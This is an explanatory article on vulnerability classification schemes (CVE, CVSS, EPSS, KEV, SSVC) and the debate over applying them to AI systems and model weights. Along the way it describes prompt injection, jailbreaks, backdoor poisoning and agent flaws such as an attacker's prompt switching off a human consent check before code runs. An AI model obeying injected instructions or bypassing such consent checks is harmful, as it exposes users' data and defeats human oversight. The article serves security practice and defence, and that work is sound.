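# Vulnerability classification schemes for AI systems and the security fields they need

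## How software vulnerabilities are named, classified and scored

Vulnerability classification schemes are shared conventions for naming, describing and rating security problems in software. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) gives each publicly known vulnerability its own identifier. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) catalogues the kinds of mistake that cause vulnerabilities, and the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) converts a coded description of a vulnerability into a severity score from 0 to 10. An organisation that runs software from many suppliers uses these schemes to work out which of its machines are vulnerable, what kind of mistake is responsible, and how urgently to deal with each vulnerability.

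The schemes developed around software that people write by hand, release in numbered versions and fix with patches. AI systems contain plenty of this software, but they also contain components produced by training, and security specialists disagree about whether the existing schemes suit AI systems. Much of the disagreement is about definitions, such as what counts as a product or what a particular CVSS metric measures.

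### Weakness, vulnerability, exploit and incident

A weakness is a general type of mistake, such as failing to check input, that can produce vulnerabilities in many products. A vulnerability is a weakness in a particular product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality (who can read information), integrity (who can alter it) or availability (whether the system works when people need it). The CVE Program's current rulebook, *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), begins its definition of a vulnerability with "an instance of one or more weaknesses in a Product that can be exploited", then widens it to any conditions or behaviours that let someone violate a security policy, even an unwritten one.

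An exploit is code or a procedure that takes advantage of a vulnerability, and an incident is an event that caused harm or nearly did. Many vulnerabilities never lead to an incident. At a CVE Program forum in July (CVE Program, 2026), the security specialist Robert Hansen described a widening gap between the number of vulnerabilities disclosed and the much smaller number that attackers use.

Incidents can also happen without a vulnerability, and often do with AI systems. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) separates sources that describe potential weaknesses from sources that document what went wrong, who was harmed and how badly. Its main example of the second kind is the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports in which an incident is an alleged harm or near-harm involving an AI system. One entry concerns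 an autonomous car that killed a pedestrian, the kind of event that can happen without an attacker or an exploit. The broader term "AI flaw" covers such cases because it means any unwanted behaviour of an AI system that is worth reporting, whether or not it is a security vulnerability.

### One record, field by field

CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) write most CVE records. The CVE Program authorises these organisations to assign CVE identifiers within a stated scope, such as "our own products" or "vulnerabilities our researchers find". Most large software suppliers are CNAs, and so are some open-source foundations, research groups and national response teams. According to the CVE Program's *CNA Fall Technical Workshop Meeting Summaries* (2025), there were 480 CNAs in October 2025, and the programme had published 46,959 records in the preceding year.

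The CVE Program's *CVE-2025-5777* (2025) is a useful example because it covers a familiar kind of memory error with an eventful history, so nearly every field is filled in. The vulnerability affects NetScaler ADC and NetScaler Gateway, Citrix network appliances that distribute incoming traffic and let employees log in remotely. The software fails to check some input properly and, as a result, reads memory it should not. Security researchers nicknamed the vulnerability CitrixBleed 2.

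The identifier consists of a year and a serial number, neither of which indicates severity. Citrix reserved the identifier on 6 June 2025 and published the record on 17 June.

Citrix was also the assigning CNA, as is usual for a supplier. Under a "right of first refusal", the CNA with the most appropriate scope, generally the supplier, gets the first chance to assign an identifier. If a vulnerability is already public and that CNA declines or doesn't respond within 72 hours, a supervising organisation has to decide whether the vulnerability exists and, if so, direct another CNA to assign an identifier. The supplier therefore tends to be the first to judge whether its own product has a vulnerability, and the first to describe it. The rules partly limit this discretion. Each identifier should correspond to one problem that someone could fix independently of others, whether or not a fix exists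 yet. A CNA also must not accept or refuse a case solely because of the type of technology, and the CVE Program lists artificial intelligence as one example.

For the affected product, Citrix gave the vendor as "NetScaler" and the products as "ADC" and "Gateway". For each product, it listed version 14.1 before build 43.56 and version 13.1 before build 58.32 as affected, and set the default for every other version to "unaffected". This is easy for a person to read but harder for a scanning tool to match against a list of installed software, because another database may file the same appliance under a different vendor and product name.

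Common Platform Enumeration (CPE) is a naming scheme meant to solve that problem. It gives each product one structured string with fixed positions for vendor, product, version and edition. In NVD's *CVE-2025-5777* (2025), the entry for the same vulnerability in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, the second product's string begins `cpe:2.3:a:citrix:netscaler_gateway`, and a version range follows. NVD's analysts also listed specially certified editions of the ADC, including a 12.1 branch missing from Citrix's structured list. A tool that relied only on Citrix's list would report an appliance on that branch as unaffected. According to the CVE Program's summary of the 2025 workshop, participants called the "affected" field perhaps the most critical in the record and the most misunderstood.

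Package URLs do a similar job for open-source software. A package URL identifies a package by where it is distributed, so `pkg:pypi/requests` means the package called "requests" on the Python Package Index. CNAs can include package URLs from version 5.2.0 of the CVE record format onwards, but the package's version number has to go elsewhere in the record. CPE is still used for commercial products, which are rarely in a public package index.

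The field for the cause of the vulnerability has two entries. Citrix chose CWE-125, an out-of-bounds read, in which a program reads past the end of the memory set aside for some data. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which adds its own information to many CVE records, chose CWE-457, the use of an uninitialised variable. This means the program reserves space for a value, never sets it, and then uses whatever the space contains. A programmer would fix the first mistake by adding a length check and the second by setting the variable. CNAs must state a type or cause, should use CWE to do so, and may list several. At the workshop, Steve Christey Coley and Connor Mullaly, who work on CWE at the non-profit organisation MITRE, urged CNAs to record why something went wrong and to keep that separate from its consequences. CISA's label looks closer to this advice, because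 an unset variable could explain the out-of-bounds read, while Citrix's label mostly describes the read itself.

Every record also needs a prose description and at least one public reference. Citrix's description of this vulnerability first placed the problem in the management interface, which administrators usually keep off the public internet. Six days later, on 23 June, Citrix corrected this to appliances configured as a gateway or login server, which face the internet by design. Anyone who had set a priority from the first description therefore had reason to reassess it. Citrix linked a support bulletin as its reference, and CISA and the CVE Program later added nine links to technical analyses, news coverage and a government listing. Citrix supplied no separate entry for the fix, so readers have to infer it from the upper end of the version ranges. For example, build 43.56 is the first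 14.1 release without the problem.

### From a vulnerability to a CVSS score

A severity score is not among the contents that the CNA rules require, though most CNAs provide one. Citrix gave this vulnerability 9.3 out of 10 and attached the coded description behind the number, a string of abbreviations that begins:

`CVSS:4.0/AV:N/AC:L`

The full string is called a vector. After the version number, each pair of codes gives one base metric and its value. For example, `AV:N` means an attack vector of Network. The table below gives all of Citrix's values in order. The definitions come from the specification of CVSS version 4.0, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), by FIRST, a US-based non-profit organisation for computer security response teams. Version 4.0 has eleven base metrics, five about how an attacker exploits the vulnerability and six about the damage.

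| Metric | What the analyst decides | Values, most severe first | Citrix's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | From how far away the attacker can reach the vulnerable system | Network, Adjacent, Local, Physical | Network |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Whether the attacker must get round a built-in security mechanism | Low, High | Low |
| Attack requirements (AT) | Whether success depends on how the system happens to be deployed or running | None, Present | None |
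| Privileges required (PR) | What access the attacker must hold before the attack | None, Low, High | None |
| User interaction (UI) | Whether a person other than the attacker must take part | None, Passive, Active | None |
| Impact on the vulnerable system (VC, VI, VA) | Loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability there | High, Low, None | High for all three |
| Impact on subsequent systems (SC, SI, SA) | The same three losses in other systems | High, Low, None | Low for all three |

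An attack vector of Network means the attacker can be one or more routers away, including anywhere on the internet. Adjacent limits the attack to a shared local network or radio range, as with Bluetooth. Local covers an attacker who uses the keyboard or a remote terminal session, or who tricks someone into opening a malicious document. Physical means the attacker has to touch the device.

Attack complexity and attack requirements are easy to confuse. Attack complexity is High if the attacker has to defeat a defence designed for security or obtain a fresh secret for each target. One such defence is address space randomisation, in which the operating system shuffles a program's memory so that an attacker cannot predict where anything lies. Attack requirements cover conditions that nobody created for security, such as a race condition, where the attack works only if two operations coincide in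 a narrow window of time. The attacker may need many attempts to win the race, but FIRST explicitly excludes time and the number of attempts from attack complexity, and attack requirements can only be None or Present. A race that the attacker wins every second time therefore gets the same value, Present, as one the attacker wins once in ten thousand attempts.

Privileges are the access an attacker has before the attack. Low means roughly an ordinary user account, and High means roughly an administrator account. An account that anyone can open for themselves does not count.

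User interaction covers only actions by someone other than the attacker. It is Passive if the victim does something ordinary, such as visiting a web page where the attacker has inserted harmful content, and Active if the victim has to take a deliberate step, such as importing a particular file or dismissing a warning.

Analysts score all five metrics on the assumption that the attacker already knows everything about the vulnerability and a good deal about the target. They disregard how hard the vulnerability was to find.

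The six impact metrics depend on where one system ends and another begins. FIRST defines the vulnerable system as computing logic with a coherent function and its own set of security policies. A part that serves only one system belongs to that system, so a database that serves only a smart speaker is part of the speaker. Anything outside that boundary is a subsequent system. A rating of High means a total loss, or a partial loss with direct and serious consequences, such as the theft of an administrator's password. Only what the attacker gains counts, so someone who could already read the data and can now also alter it has caused an integrity impact but no confidentiality impact. FIRST put human safety in the optional metric groups, so the base metrics have no value for injury to people.

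Software converts the vector to a score by looking up a value in a table and subtracting a small correction. To build the table, FIRST's working group divided about 15 million combinations of metric values into 270 sets of comparable severity, called MacroVectors. Experts compared examples from the sets, and the group used their judgements to rank the sets from least to most severe. It then spread the available scores over the ranking, keeping the boundaries between severity bands compatible with version 3: Low up to 3.9, Medium up to 6.9, High up to 8.9 and Critical from 9.0.

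Six questions determine the MacroVector, and 0 is the most severe answer to each. Citrix's vector comes out as follows.

1. Attack vector, privileges and user interaction together: Network, None and None give level 0 of three.
2. Attack complexity and attack requirements: Low and None give level 0 of two.
3. Impact on the vulnerable system: High confidentiality and High integrity impact give level 0 of three.
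4. Impact on subsequent systems: with no High value among them, this is level 2, the mildest of three.
5. Exploit maturity, meaning what is known about real attacks: Citrix left it blank, and a blank counts as the worst case, level 0 of three.
6. The importance of the affected properties to the organisation concerned: this is blank too, and again level 0, of two.

The third and sixth questions overlap, so together they allow five combinations instead of six. This gives the 270 sets (3 × 2 × 5 × 3 × 3).

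The correction adjusts for differences in severity within a set. For each question, the software counts the single-step changes between the vector and the most severe vector in its set, then divides that count by the largest number possible there. It multiplies the fraction by the difference in score between this set and the next one down. It then averages the results over the questions, subtracts the average from the table value and rounds to one decimal place. Citrix's vector is the most severe in its set, so its score stays at the table value of 9.3. If Citrix had rated the availability impact Low instead of High, the vector would have been in the same set but one step from the top, and its score would have dropped by a fraction of a point at most.

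Citrix's three Low ratings for subsequent systems do not affect the score. Level 2 is the lowest level for that question, so there is no lower set to measure a difference against, and the software skips the question. The score would still be 9.3 if all three ratings were None. An analyst who fills in only the base metrics can reach just 36 of the 270 sets, because the rest depend on threat or environmental values.

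Those values belong to the other groups of metrics. The threat group has a single metric, exploit maturity, with which an organisation records whether attackers are using the vulnerability or whether sample exploit code is public. With the environmental group, the organisation can override base values to suit its own network and mark which losses would harm it most. A supplemental group adds context, such as whether an attacker could automate the attack, but doesn't affect the score. FIRST intends suppliers to publish base values and users to add threat and environmental ones, and it wants scores built from base metrics alone to be labelled "CVSS-B". According to speakers at the 2025 workshop, organisations tend to use only the supplier's base score. A blank exploit maturity counts as "Attacked", so that score is calculated as if attacks were under way.

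Analysts also disagree about which values to give the CVSS metrics. NVD's score for CitrixBleed 2, which GCVE's *CVE-2025-5777* (2025) reproduces, is 7.5, which is High rather than Critical. Part of the difference from Citrix's score may come from the arithmetic, since NVD used version 3.1 of CVSS. The larger difference is that NVD recorded a High loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity or availability, while Citrix rated all three High. NVD's ratings are a natural choice for a vulnerability that leaks memory. Citrix's are defensible if the leaked memory contains something that lets an attacker log in and take control, because FIRST asks analysts to score the final outcome they are confident an attacker can achieve. Citrix did not give its reasons in the record. Even in an ordinary case, then, the score depends on how many of the later consequences the analyst counts.

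### Likelihood, known exploitation and decisions

Cisco Talos' *Less panic patching, more precision* contrasts a vulnerability with a CVSS score of 9.8 that nobody is exploiting with one scored 7.2 that attackers started exploiting this morning. Sorting by CVSS score puts the 9.8 first, even though the 7.2 is more urgent. Three further schemes address this problem.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is a statistical model that estimates the probability that someone will exploit a given vulnerability within the next 30 days. Each score comes with a percentile, which is easily confused with the probability. GitHub (2024) gives the example of a score of 90.534% at the 95th percentile, meaning that the predicted chance of exploitation is 90.534% and that 95% of other vulnerabilities are less likely to be exploited. Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2025-5777* shows an EPSS score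 of 0.691 for CitrixBleed 2, at the 98.6th percentile, though scores change as new evidence arrives. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* announced a fifth version of the model for 15 June 2026, covering more than 318,000 published CVEs. The company reported that the new version scored 0.633 and its predecessor 0.514 on a measure where random guessing would score about 0.025 and perfect ranking 1.0. It also calculated that an organisation fixing everything with a CVSS score of 7.0 or more would have to act on over half of all published vulnerabilities.

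CISA adds a vulnerability to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue once it has evidence that attackers have used it, and sets a deadline by which US federal agencies must act. It added CitrixBleed 2 on 10 July 2025 with a deadline of 11 July. According to a security researcher's article that CISA linked from the CVE record, exploitation began in mid-June. A listing is therefore strong evidence of exploitation, but a vulnerability may be missing from the catalogue only because nobody has confirmed its exploitation yet.

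Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) gives the user an action instead of a score. CERT/CC, the vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, published the first version in 2019, a year after criticising CVSS. The user reaches the action by answering one question at each branch of a decision tree. A supplier deciding whether to write a patch and a hospital deciding whether to install one can use different trees. For CitrixBleed 2, CISA recorded three answers in the CVE record: exploitation is active, an attacker can automate the attack, and the technical impact is total. It left out the final action, which depends on who is making the decision. A "total" impact is more consistent with Citrix's three High ratings than with NVD's assessment that only confidentiality is affected.

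### The parts of an AI system and the attacks on them

CitrixBleed 2 is a vulnerability in one product from one supplier. An AI system usually has several parts, often from different organisations, and any of them can be vulnerable. One example is an airline's customer-service assistant built on a language model.

The model is trained on text or other examples, called training data. Training produces the weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how the model responds to any input. Serving software loads the weights onto processors, accepts requests and returns the output. It is conventional code and has the usual kinds of bug. The system prompt is a set of instructions that the airline places before every conversation, such as to discuss only travel and to be polite. A retrieval store holds documents, here perhaps fare rules and baggage policies, from which the system fetches relevant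 passages to add to the model's input. Tools are functions that the model can call, for example to look up a booking or issue a refund. An AI agent is a system in which a model chooses and carries out actions through such tools. The application surrounds all these parts and includes the website, the login, the permission checks and the code that passes text from one part to another.

When a customer writes a message, the application combines it with the system prompt and the retrieved passages, and the serving software runs the model on the combined text. If the model calls a tool, the result goes into the input and the model runs again. The model receives the airline's instructions, the customer's question and sentences from a document that a stranger may have written as one stream of text.

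Krawczyk and colleagues cite an analysis of 500 attacks in a dataset based on MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems. The analysis placed 53.6% of the attacks at the model level, 35.2% at the data level and 11.2% at the deployment level. Many attacks go unreported, as Krawczyk and colleagues point out, so these shares are weak evidence of what attackers do most.

Six types of attack recur throughout the literature. The first four apply to machine learning in general, and the last two mainly to language models.

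- Evasion: the attacker alters an input so that a trained model misjudges it, for instance by changing a malicious file just enough for a detector to pass it as harmless.
- Poisoning: the attacker tampers with the data from which a model learns, either to make it worse in general or to plant a particular behaviour.
- Model extraction, also known as model theft: the attacker sends a model many queries and uses the answers to build a working copy or to recover its weights.
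- Membership inference: the attacker works out from a model's responses whether a particular record, such as one patient's file, was in the training data.
- Prompt injection: text from an untrusted source enters the input of a language model, which follows it as if it were an instruction.
- Jailbreak: an input makes a model produce output that its developer meant it to refuse.

Jailbreaks and prompt injections usually differ in who is attacking whom, although people often treat them as the same thing and a single piece of text can be both. A typical jailbreak is a user's attempt to defeat the developer's restrictions, whereas the user is the victim of a typical prompt injection. For example, a customer asks the airline's assistant to summarise an email, and the email contains a hidden instruction to send the customer's booking details to somebody else.

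## The case for keeping the existing schemes

Some security specialists think AI systems need no vulnerability scheme of their own. In their view, an AI system is a software product with a trained model inside it, and most of its patchable problems are in the code around the model. CVE records already describe problems in code. Even *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), a proposal for documenting AI systems that calls for separate identifiers for safety hazards, leaves security vulnerabilities to CVE.

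Several recent CVE records fit this view well. One, reproduced by GCVE, is CVE-2026-78379, which concerns Strands Agents Tools, an Amazon package of functions that AI agents can call. One function runs Python code and normally asks a person for consent first. Another, called batch, calls other functions and passes on the settings it receives. An attacker's prompt could make the model use batch to pass a setting that switched off the consent request, and the attacker's code could then run on the machine hosting the agent. Amazon fixed the problem in version 0.8.5 without having to change any model. The record lists the product, the range of affected versions and the fix.

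HiddenLayer's *Innovation Hub*, a collection of findings from an AI security company, lists similar identifiers for Mistral Vibe, a coding agent from the French model developer Mistral. The vulnerability is in an ordinary permission check, which decides whether the agent can run a command without asking the user. The check ignored any environment variables set in front of the command, although these can change how a permitted program such as Git behaves. An attacker could therefore run arbitrary code through an approved program.

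### NVIDIA's argument, attack by attack

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* goes further and argues that models should almost never have CVE identifiers. NVIDIA, a chip maker, also publishes software for running models, so under its position, some of its own products would receive identifiers.

According to NVIDIA, most proposals for a model CVE describe a bug in the software that loads or serves the model, tampering in the supply chain, or a statistical property of the model such as memorisation or bias, rather than a vulnerability in the model itself. It suggests asking whether the model failed at its intended function, turning inputs into outputs, in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific enough to that model that an identifier would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA thinks the answer to both questions is nearly always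 no.

Its main analogy is blind SQL injection. An attacker enters SQL, the language applications use to query databases, into a field such as a search box and recovers secret data one bit at a time from the application's responses. The database answers every query correctly. The vulnerability is in the application, because it let the attacker's text into the query. NVIDIA thinks a model that responds to hostile inputs is in the same position as the database.

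The analogy is weaker for language models. A database offers a reliable way to separate a user's text from the query, and an application is vulnerable when its developer doesn't use it. A language model has no equally reliable way to keep instructions and untrusted documents apart. The application's developer can still limit what happens next, for example by requiring a person's consent before code runs. Such measures, including Amazon's fix, limit the damage but don't remove the cause.

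NVIDIA applies its reasoning to each of the main attacks on models.

Small changes to a picture of a stop sign can make an image classifier read it as a speed limit sign, which is an example of evasion. NVIDIA also classes jailbreaks as evasion. It argues that in both cases the model applies its parameters as trained, and the fault is that the application does not detect or limit hostile inputs. The CVE Program's current rules give this argument some support. Under them, CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) should not treat the ability to get past "inherently imperfect" detection as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific vulnerability. A spam filter that misses some spam is not vulnerable for that reason alone, and one could say the same of a model that refuses most harmful requests. The argument is less convincing for the stop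 sign, because a carmaker buys a vision model to read signs correctly and probably cannot write a separate check that recognises every altered sign.

NVIDIA attributes model extraction, or theft, to unrestricted queries and overly detailed outputs, such as logits, the raw scores a model gives each possible next piece of text. The service's operator controls both and can change them without retraining the model. Extraction is probably NVIDIA's strongest example, because the operator is usually also the victim and there may be no downstream users to warn.

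**Training-data leakage.** This category includes membership inference and attacks that make a model reproduce parts of its training data. NVIDIA attributes both partly to overfitting, in which a model learns the details of its training examples too closely, but it places the remedy at the level of the whole system, in query monitoring and differential privacy. Query monitoring does belong there, but differential privacy usually involves adding noise during training, which an application developer who downloads a finished model cannot do. At least part of the fault therefore seems to lie in the model.

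Some model file formats, including Python's pickle, can contain code that runs when software loads the file. NVIDIA attributes this problem to the format and the loading software, because converting the file to a safer format removes the risk. The CVE rules support this view, since CVE Numbering Authorities must not count general-purpose malicious code as a vulnerability in itself. Software that unexpectedly runs such code when it opens a file has a more familiar kind of vulnerability.

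**Poisoning.** Poisoning can leave a model with a backdoor, so that it behaves normally until a hidden trigger appears in the input. The poisoned weights are then a particular file that people can identify and replace. NVIDIA makes its one exception for deliberately backdoored models, which it accepts may warrant a CVE, although it thinks checking where data and models came from is often a better remedy. The CVE rules also allow such a CVE, since CNAs may treat a product that someone has modified to become malicious as a vulnerability.

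The exception matters because it is a concession that model weights can be the affected component. It is also hard to limit to deliberate attacks. For example, a public model's training data might happen to include a working password, which the model reproduces whenever a user types a certain phrase. Nobody planted the password, but the problem is specific to one set of weights, it breaches confidentiality, and users can stop distributing those weights or replace them. NVIDIA would presumably call this memorisation, and so expected behaviour, but users would have to respond in much the same way whatever the developer intended.

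Under the CVE rules, software can behave as configured and still have a vulnerability. CNAs should treat default settings as vulnerabilities if they cause surprising or poorly documented security behaviour, but may decide that a consistently documented and widely known default is not a vulnerability. If the same reasoning applied to models, a well-known susceptibility that all of them share would not need an identifier, but an undocumented and surprising behaviour of one model might.

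### AI as ordinary software

In August 2023, two CISA officials, Lai and Spring, made a broader case for using existing practices in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*. They describe AI as software that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions by statistical reasoning, and conclude that its developers should follow the same security practices as other software developers, including the use of CVE identifiers. For instance, programs that process model files should guard against untrusted code and be written in languages that prevent common memory errors.

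Lai and Spring discuss inputs that make a car misbehave or that hide an object from security-camera software. They say these differ in practice from ordinary failures to check input, even if the idea is similar. But they argue that AI-specific protections matter mainly once the rest of the system is secure, because an attacker who wants to change a model's output can either alter its inputs or break into the server and change the output directly.

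This is sensible advice for an organisation that hasn't patched known vulnerabilities in its AI server. It helps less with an AI agent on a well-defended server, where a hidden instruction in an email may be the attacker's easiest way in.

Lai and Spring also differ from NVIDIA on models. They want software bills of materials, which list a product's components, to include models and the data and other things models depend on. Once a model is on such a list, it is natural to record vulnerabilities against it, as for any other component. "AI is software" is therefore a good argument for using CVE, but it does not support NVIDIA's claim that models should almost never have identifiers.

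### What the CVE Program has decided

The CVE Program has never excluded models. Three of its board members discussed the programme's neutrality about technology in *Expected Impact of the CNA Rules 4.0*, an episode of its podcast, We Speak CVE. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024) for 17 April report that workshop participants applied the draft CNA rules to a set of supposed AI vulnerabilities and concluded that there was no reason not to assign identifiers to vulnerabilities in large language models. That conclusion counts against NVIDIA's general exclusion, but it leaves open which behaviours are vulnerabilities.

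These discussions led to an AI Working Group. The *CVE Board Meeting Notes* for 21 August 2024 list four topics it was considering. The group regarded vulnerabilities in AI tools as straightforward. It was less sure whether poor-quality output could be a vulnerability, or whether one exists when an organisation applies a product trained on medical conditions to business problems. It also asked how to identify the version of an AI service that changes daily or more often. The board compared this problem with existing questions about cloud services.

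By December 2024, one board member was pressing for clear limits on what should get an identifier. The *CVE Board Meeting Notes* for 11 December record the worry that outside organisations might otherwise define the scope for AI, perhaps inconsistently. The working group, which had grown to 30 members, prepared a survey asking when people would assign an identifier. In January it reported "surprisingly mixed results" (CVE Program, *CVE Board Meeting Notes*, 2025). The notes give no figures, so it is unclear how much the answers differed or which cases caused disagreement. The group was also still working out how to distinguish terms such as "model" and "system", so some of the disagreement may have been about words.

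The CVE Program published its second blog post on AI on 18 February 2025. Its *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) for the following day show that the working group then sought comments from CNAs and other AI groups to refine the discussion. It was working alongside a second group that was revising CWE's entries for AI.

Keller reports in *No CVE, no problem?*, an article for the security company Zafran, that the working group decided early on to distinguish prompt injections that only get past a detector from those that cause a conventional security problem. If hidden text gets the airline's assistant from the previous section to write a rude poem, the injection has probably only defeated a filter and would generally get no identifier. If the text makes the assistant send a customer's booking details to a stranger, the injection exposes personal data and could get one. This distinction is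 consistent with the CNA rules, under which behaviour without a security impact should not count as a vulnerability. It is also more useful than asking whether the model worked as designed, because an analyst can observe the security impact.

By October 2025, the group had a draft playbook for organisations releasing products with AI. According to the *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* for 1 October 2025, the draft covered loading malicious model files, prompt injection and when to assign an identifier. The group stressed that most problems arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves, which is close to NVIDIA's view but allows for more exceptions. Board members discussed whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post, and supported adding case studies to the CVE website.

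The CVE Program does not appear to have published a final version since. Its July 2026 forum was about using AI to discover vulnerabilities in software of all kinds. CNAs therefore still have to apply general rules to AI systems and use their own judgement in difficult cases.

### AI developers as numbering authorities

Much of that judgement falls to AI companies that are CNAs, because they have the right of first refusal for their own products. OpenAI's policy, published on 20 November (OpenAI, 2025), covers externally reported technical vulnerabilities that could reasonably compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, distributed software or data. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and similar problems with a model's behaviour or content, and asks people to report them through separate safety channels.

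Even within that scope, many vulnerabilities will not get an identifier. OpenAI generally assigns identifiers to vulnerabilities in software it distributes, but not to problems on its own servers. It also requires the vulnerability to be exploitable and "important". It excludes misconfigurations, purely informational findings, and fixes that only add an extra layer of defence.

A serious vulnerability in software that customers install would normally get a CVE record, but an equally serious one on OpenAI's servers generally would not. The policy does not mention prompt injection. A prompt injection attack that stole a user's data might well count as a technical vulnerability, but the exclusion for servers would usually apply if the weakness were in a service that OpenAI hosts.

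CVE itself does not require this exclusion. In June 2024 Microsoft began issuing CVE identifiers for cloud vulnerabilities that customers do not need to act on, and Google announced a similar approach later that year. A CNA's policy also cannot override the programme's rules, so a refusal by OpenAI is not necessarily final.

Other AI developers' roles in the CVE programme vary. Microsoft and Google were assigning CVE identifiers for their products before the current disagreement. *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (Infosecurity Magazine, April 2026) quoted the CISA official Lindsey Cerkovnik as saying that AI companies "should be better represented" in the programme. An expert at ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, described Anthropic as a potential CNA, which suggests that it was not one at the time. Companies that study AI security but don't develop major models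 can also be CNAs. HiddenLayer, for example, became one in December 2023.

The officials were mainly interested in AI companies as finders of other people's vulnerabilities. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* has the same focus. It sets terms for companies whose models may find vulnerabilities faster than existing processes can handle them. The pilot lasts six months, and the programme will then review it. Participants must provide reproducible evidence, have people validate the findings and identify the cause using CWE. They must also contact the supplier before going public and, where feasible, propose a fix or mitigation.

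Participants in the pilot may not assign an identifier if the affected product's supplier is itself a CNA. Otherwise, they can assign one after 72 hours if no other CNA has done so. OpenAI is a CNA, so another AI company that found a vulnerability in OpenAI's software would have to leave the assignment to OpenAI. The pilot may produce many more CVE records with the help of AI, but it does not establish when a model should have one.

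### Many applications, one model

The most serious difficulty with attributing every fault to an application is that many applications may use the same model. Suppose a hundred companies build products on one set of downloadable weights. A researcher finds a short phrase that, in a document, reliably makes this version of the model call whatever tool the document names. The previous version ignores the phrase. If the fault belongs to the applications, it could have a hundred CVE records. More likely it would have only a few, because most of the companies would never learn what had happened to the others. A reader of those records might not realise that they had a common cause.

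Conventional software handles shared components better. If a library is vulnerable, the suppliers and users of every product containing it can search for a single identifier for the library. Keller writes that without one, findings are scattered across blogs and advisories, suppliers use different labels for the same problem, and scanners have no identifier to check for. Zafran sells software for prioritising vulnerabilities, so it has a commercial interest in better identifiers, but these difficulties would arise whenever several organisations had to deal with the same unnamed problem.

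An identifier for the model would only partly solve this. At the July forum, Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat explained how inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers already make it hard to connect a vulnerable component to the products that contain it. Olandt recommended putting package URLs for the original components in software bills of materials. Models would need something similar, because a hospital could not use a model's CVE record if it did not know which model its supplier had built into a product. This makes Lai and Spring's proposal to list models more important.

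NVIDIA replies to such objections that CVE identifiers should be assigned where they lead to a remedy. A record saying that a model can be jailbroken would be true of almost every language model and would not help a security team choose between them. Thousands of such records would make the useful ones harder to find. The CVE Program applies a similar principle in its pilot, where participants should not assign an identifier if an attack is technically possible only in installations that are unsupported or lack real-world security relevance.

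The reply is even stronger for hosted models. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI flaws, points out that users often cannot see which version of a hosted service they are using, and that a problem may no longer be reproducible after the provider fixes it. If the provider has changed the model for everyone, users have no patch to install.

But companies can respond without installing a patch. In the hypothetical example, they could return to the previous weights or disconnect the model from sensitive tools until a new version arrived. Customers of a hosted model could search their logs for the phrase to see whether anyone had used it against them before the fix. When a supplier is unlikely to provide a patch, Keller recommends tighter permissions for tools and checks on inputs and outputs. People need to know about a problem before they can do any of this, and they need to be able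 to tell whether two reports concern the same one.

The CVE Program also requires less for an identifier than NVIDIA does, since a fix need not exist yet. Jerry Gamblin, a security researcher at Empirical Security, described CVE at the July forum as a system for naming vulnerabilities. Ray Carney of the security company Tenable said that a record establishes that a vulnerability exists, not whether an organisation should deal with it first. Microsoft's and Google's records for cloud vulnerabilities fit this view, even though customers have nothing to install.

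NVIDIA is therefore right about susceptibilities that practically all models share, and about bugs in the software around them. Its argument does not hold for reproducible behaviour that is specific to one version of a model, harms confidentiality, integrity or availability, and affects everyone who builds on that version. The existing rules allow a CVE record for such behaviour, whether or not anyone caused it deliberately. The practical obstacle is that the model's developer will often be the first to decide whether to assign a record, and may have a policy like OpenAI's that treats the model's behaviour as a safety matter.

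## The case for adding AI-specific severity ratings

After an AI vulnerability receives a CVE record, the product's users still have to decide how urgently to deal with it. Analysts can calculate a CVSS score for a vulnerability in an AI assistant just as they can for one in a network appliance, but some security specialists think the score leaves out too much. For example, CVSS has no metric for whether an assistant can act without asking for approval. These specialists would keep CVE identifiers and add severity ratings designed for AI.

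Microsoft and OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, have each designed an AI-specific severity rating. Microsoft's analysts rate severity by looking up an attack and its consequences in a table. OWASP's system raises a CVSS score according to what the affected AI agent can do.

### Microsoft's severity table

Microsoft rates vulnerabilities as Critical, Important, Moderate or Low. Its security response centre uses its AI severity table as a guideline when sorting incoming reports, and also considers how easy each vulnerability is to exploit. The table covers two kinds of attack. In "inference manipulation", an attacker changes a model's response to a particular request without changing the model. In "inferential information disclosure", an attacker uses a model's responses to deduce information about its training data, its weights or other people's inputs.

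Inference manipulation includes prompt injection and input perturbation (Microsoft's name for evasion). Both are rated Critical if the attacker can steal another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. If the user has to do something, such as click a link, the rating is Important. An attack that only influences the model's output has no severity rating in the table.

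*Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* explained Microsoft's reasoning for the first version in August 2023. Microsoft considers the ability to insert text into a prompt a vulnerability only if the text substantially changes what the model does, for instance by making it perform a completely different task. It called this "command injection", partly because the instruction could also be in an image. The severity depends on how the product uses the manipulated response. If only the attacker sees the response, the case is out of scope. The severity is higher if other people see it or are affected by decisions based on it. A distorted summary could therefore be out of scope in a private chat but serious in a report that a whole department reads.

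For inferential disclosure, the rating depends on the attack and on how confidential the data is:

| What the attacker works out | Confidential or highly confidential | General | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a record was in the training data | Moderate | Low | Low |
| A sensitive property of the training data as a whole | Moderate | Low | Low |
| An unknown attribute of a training record | Important | Moderate | Low |
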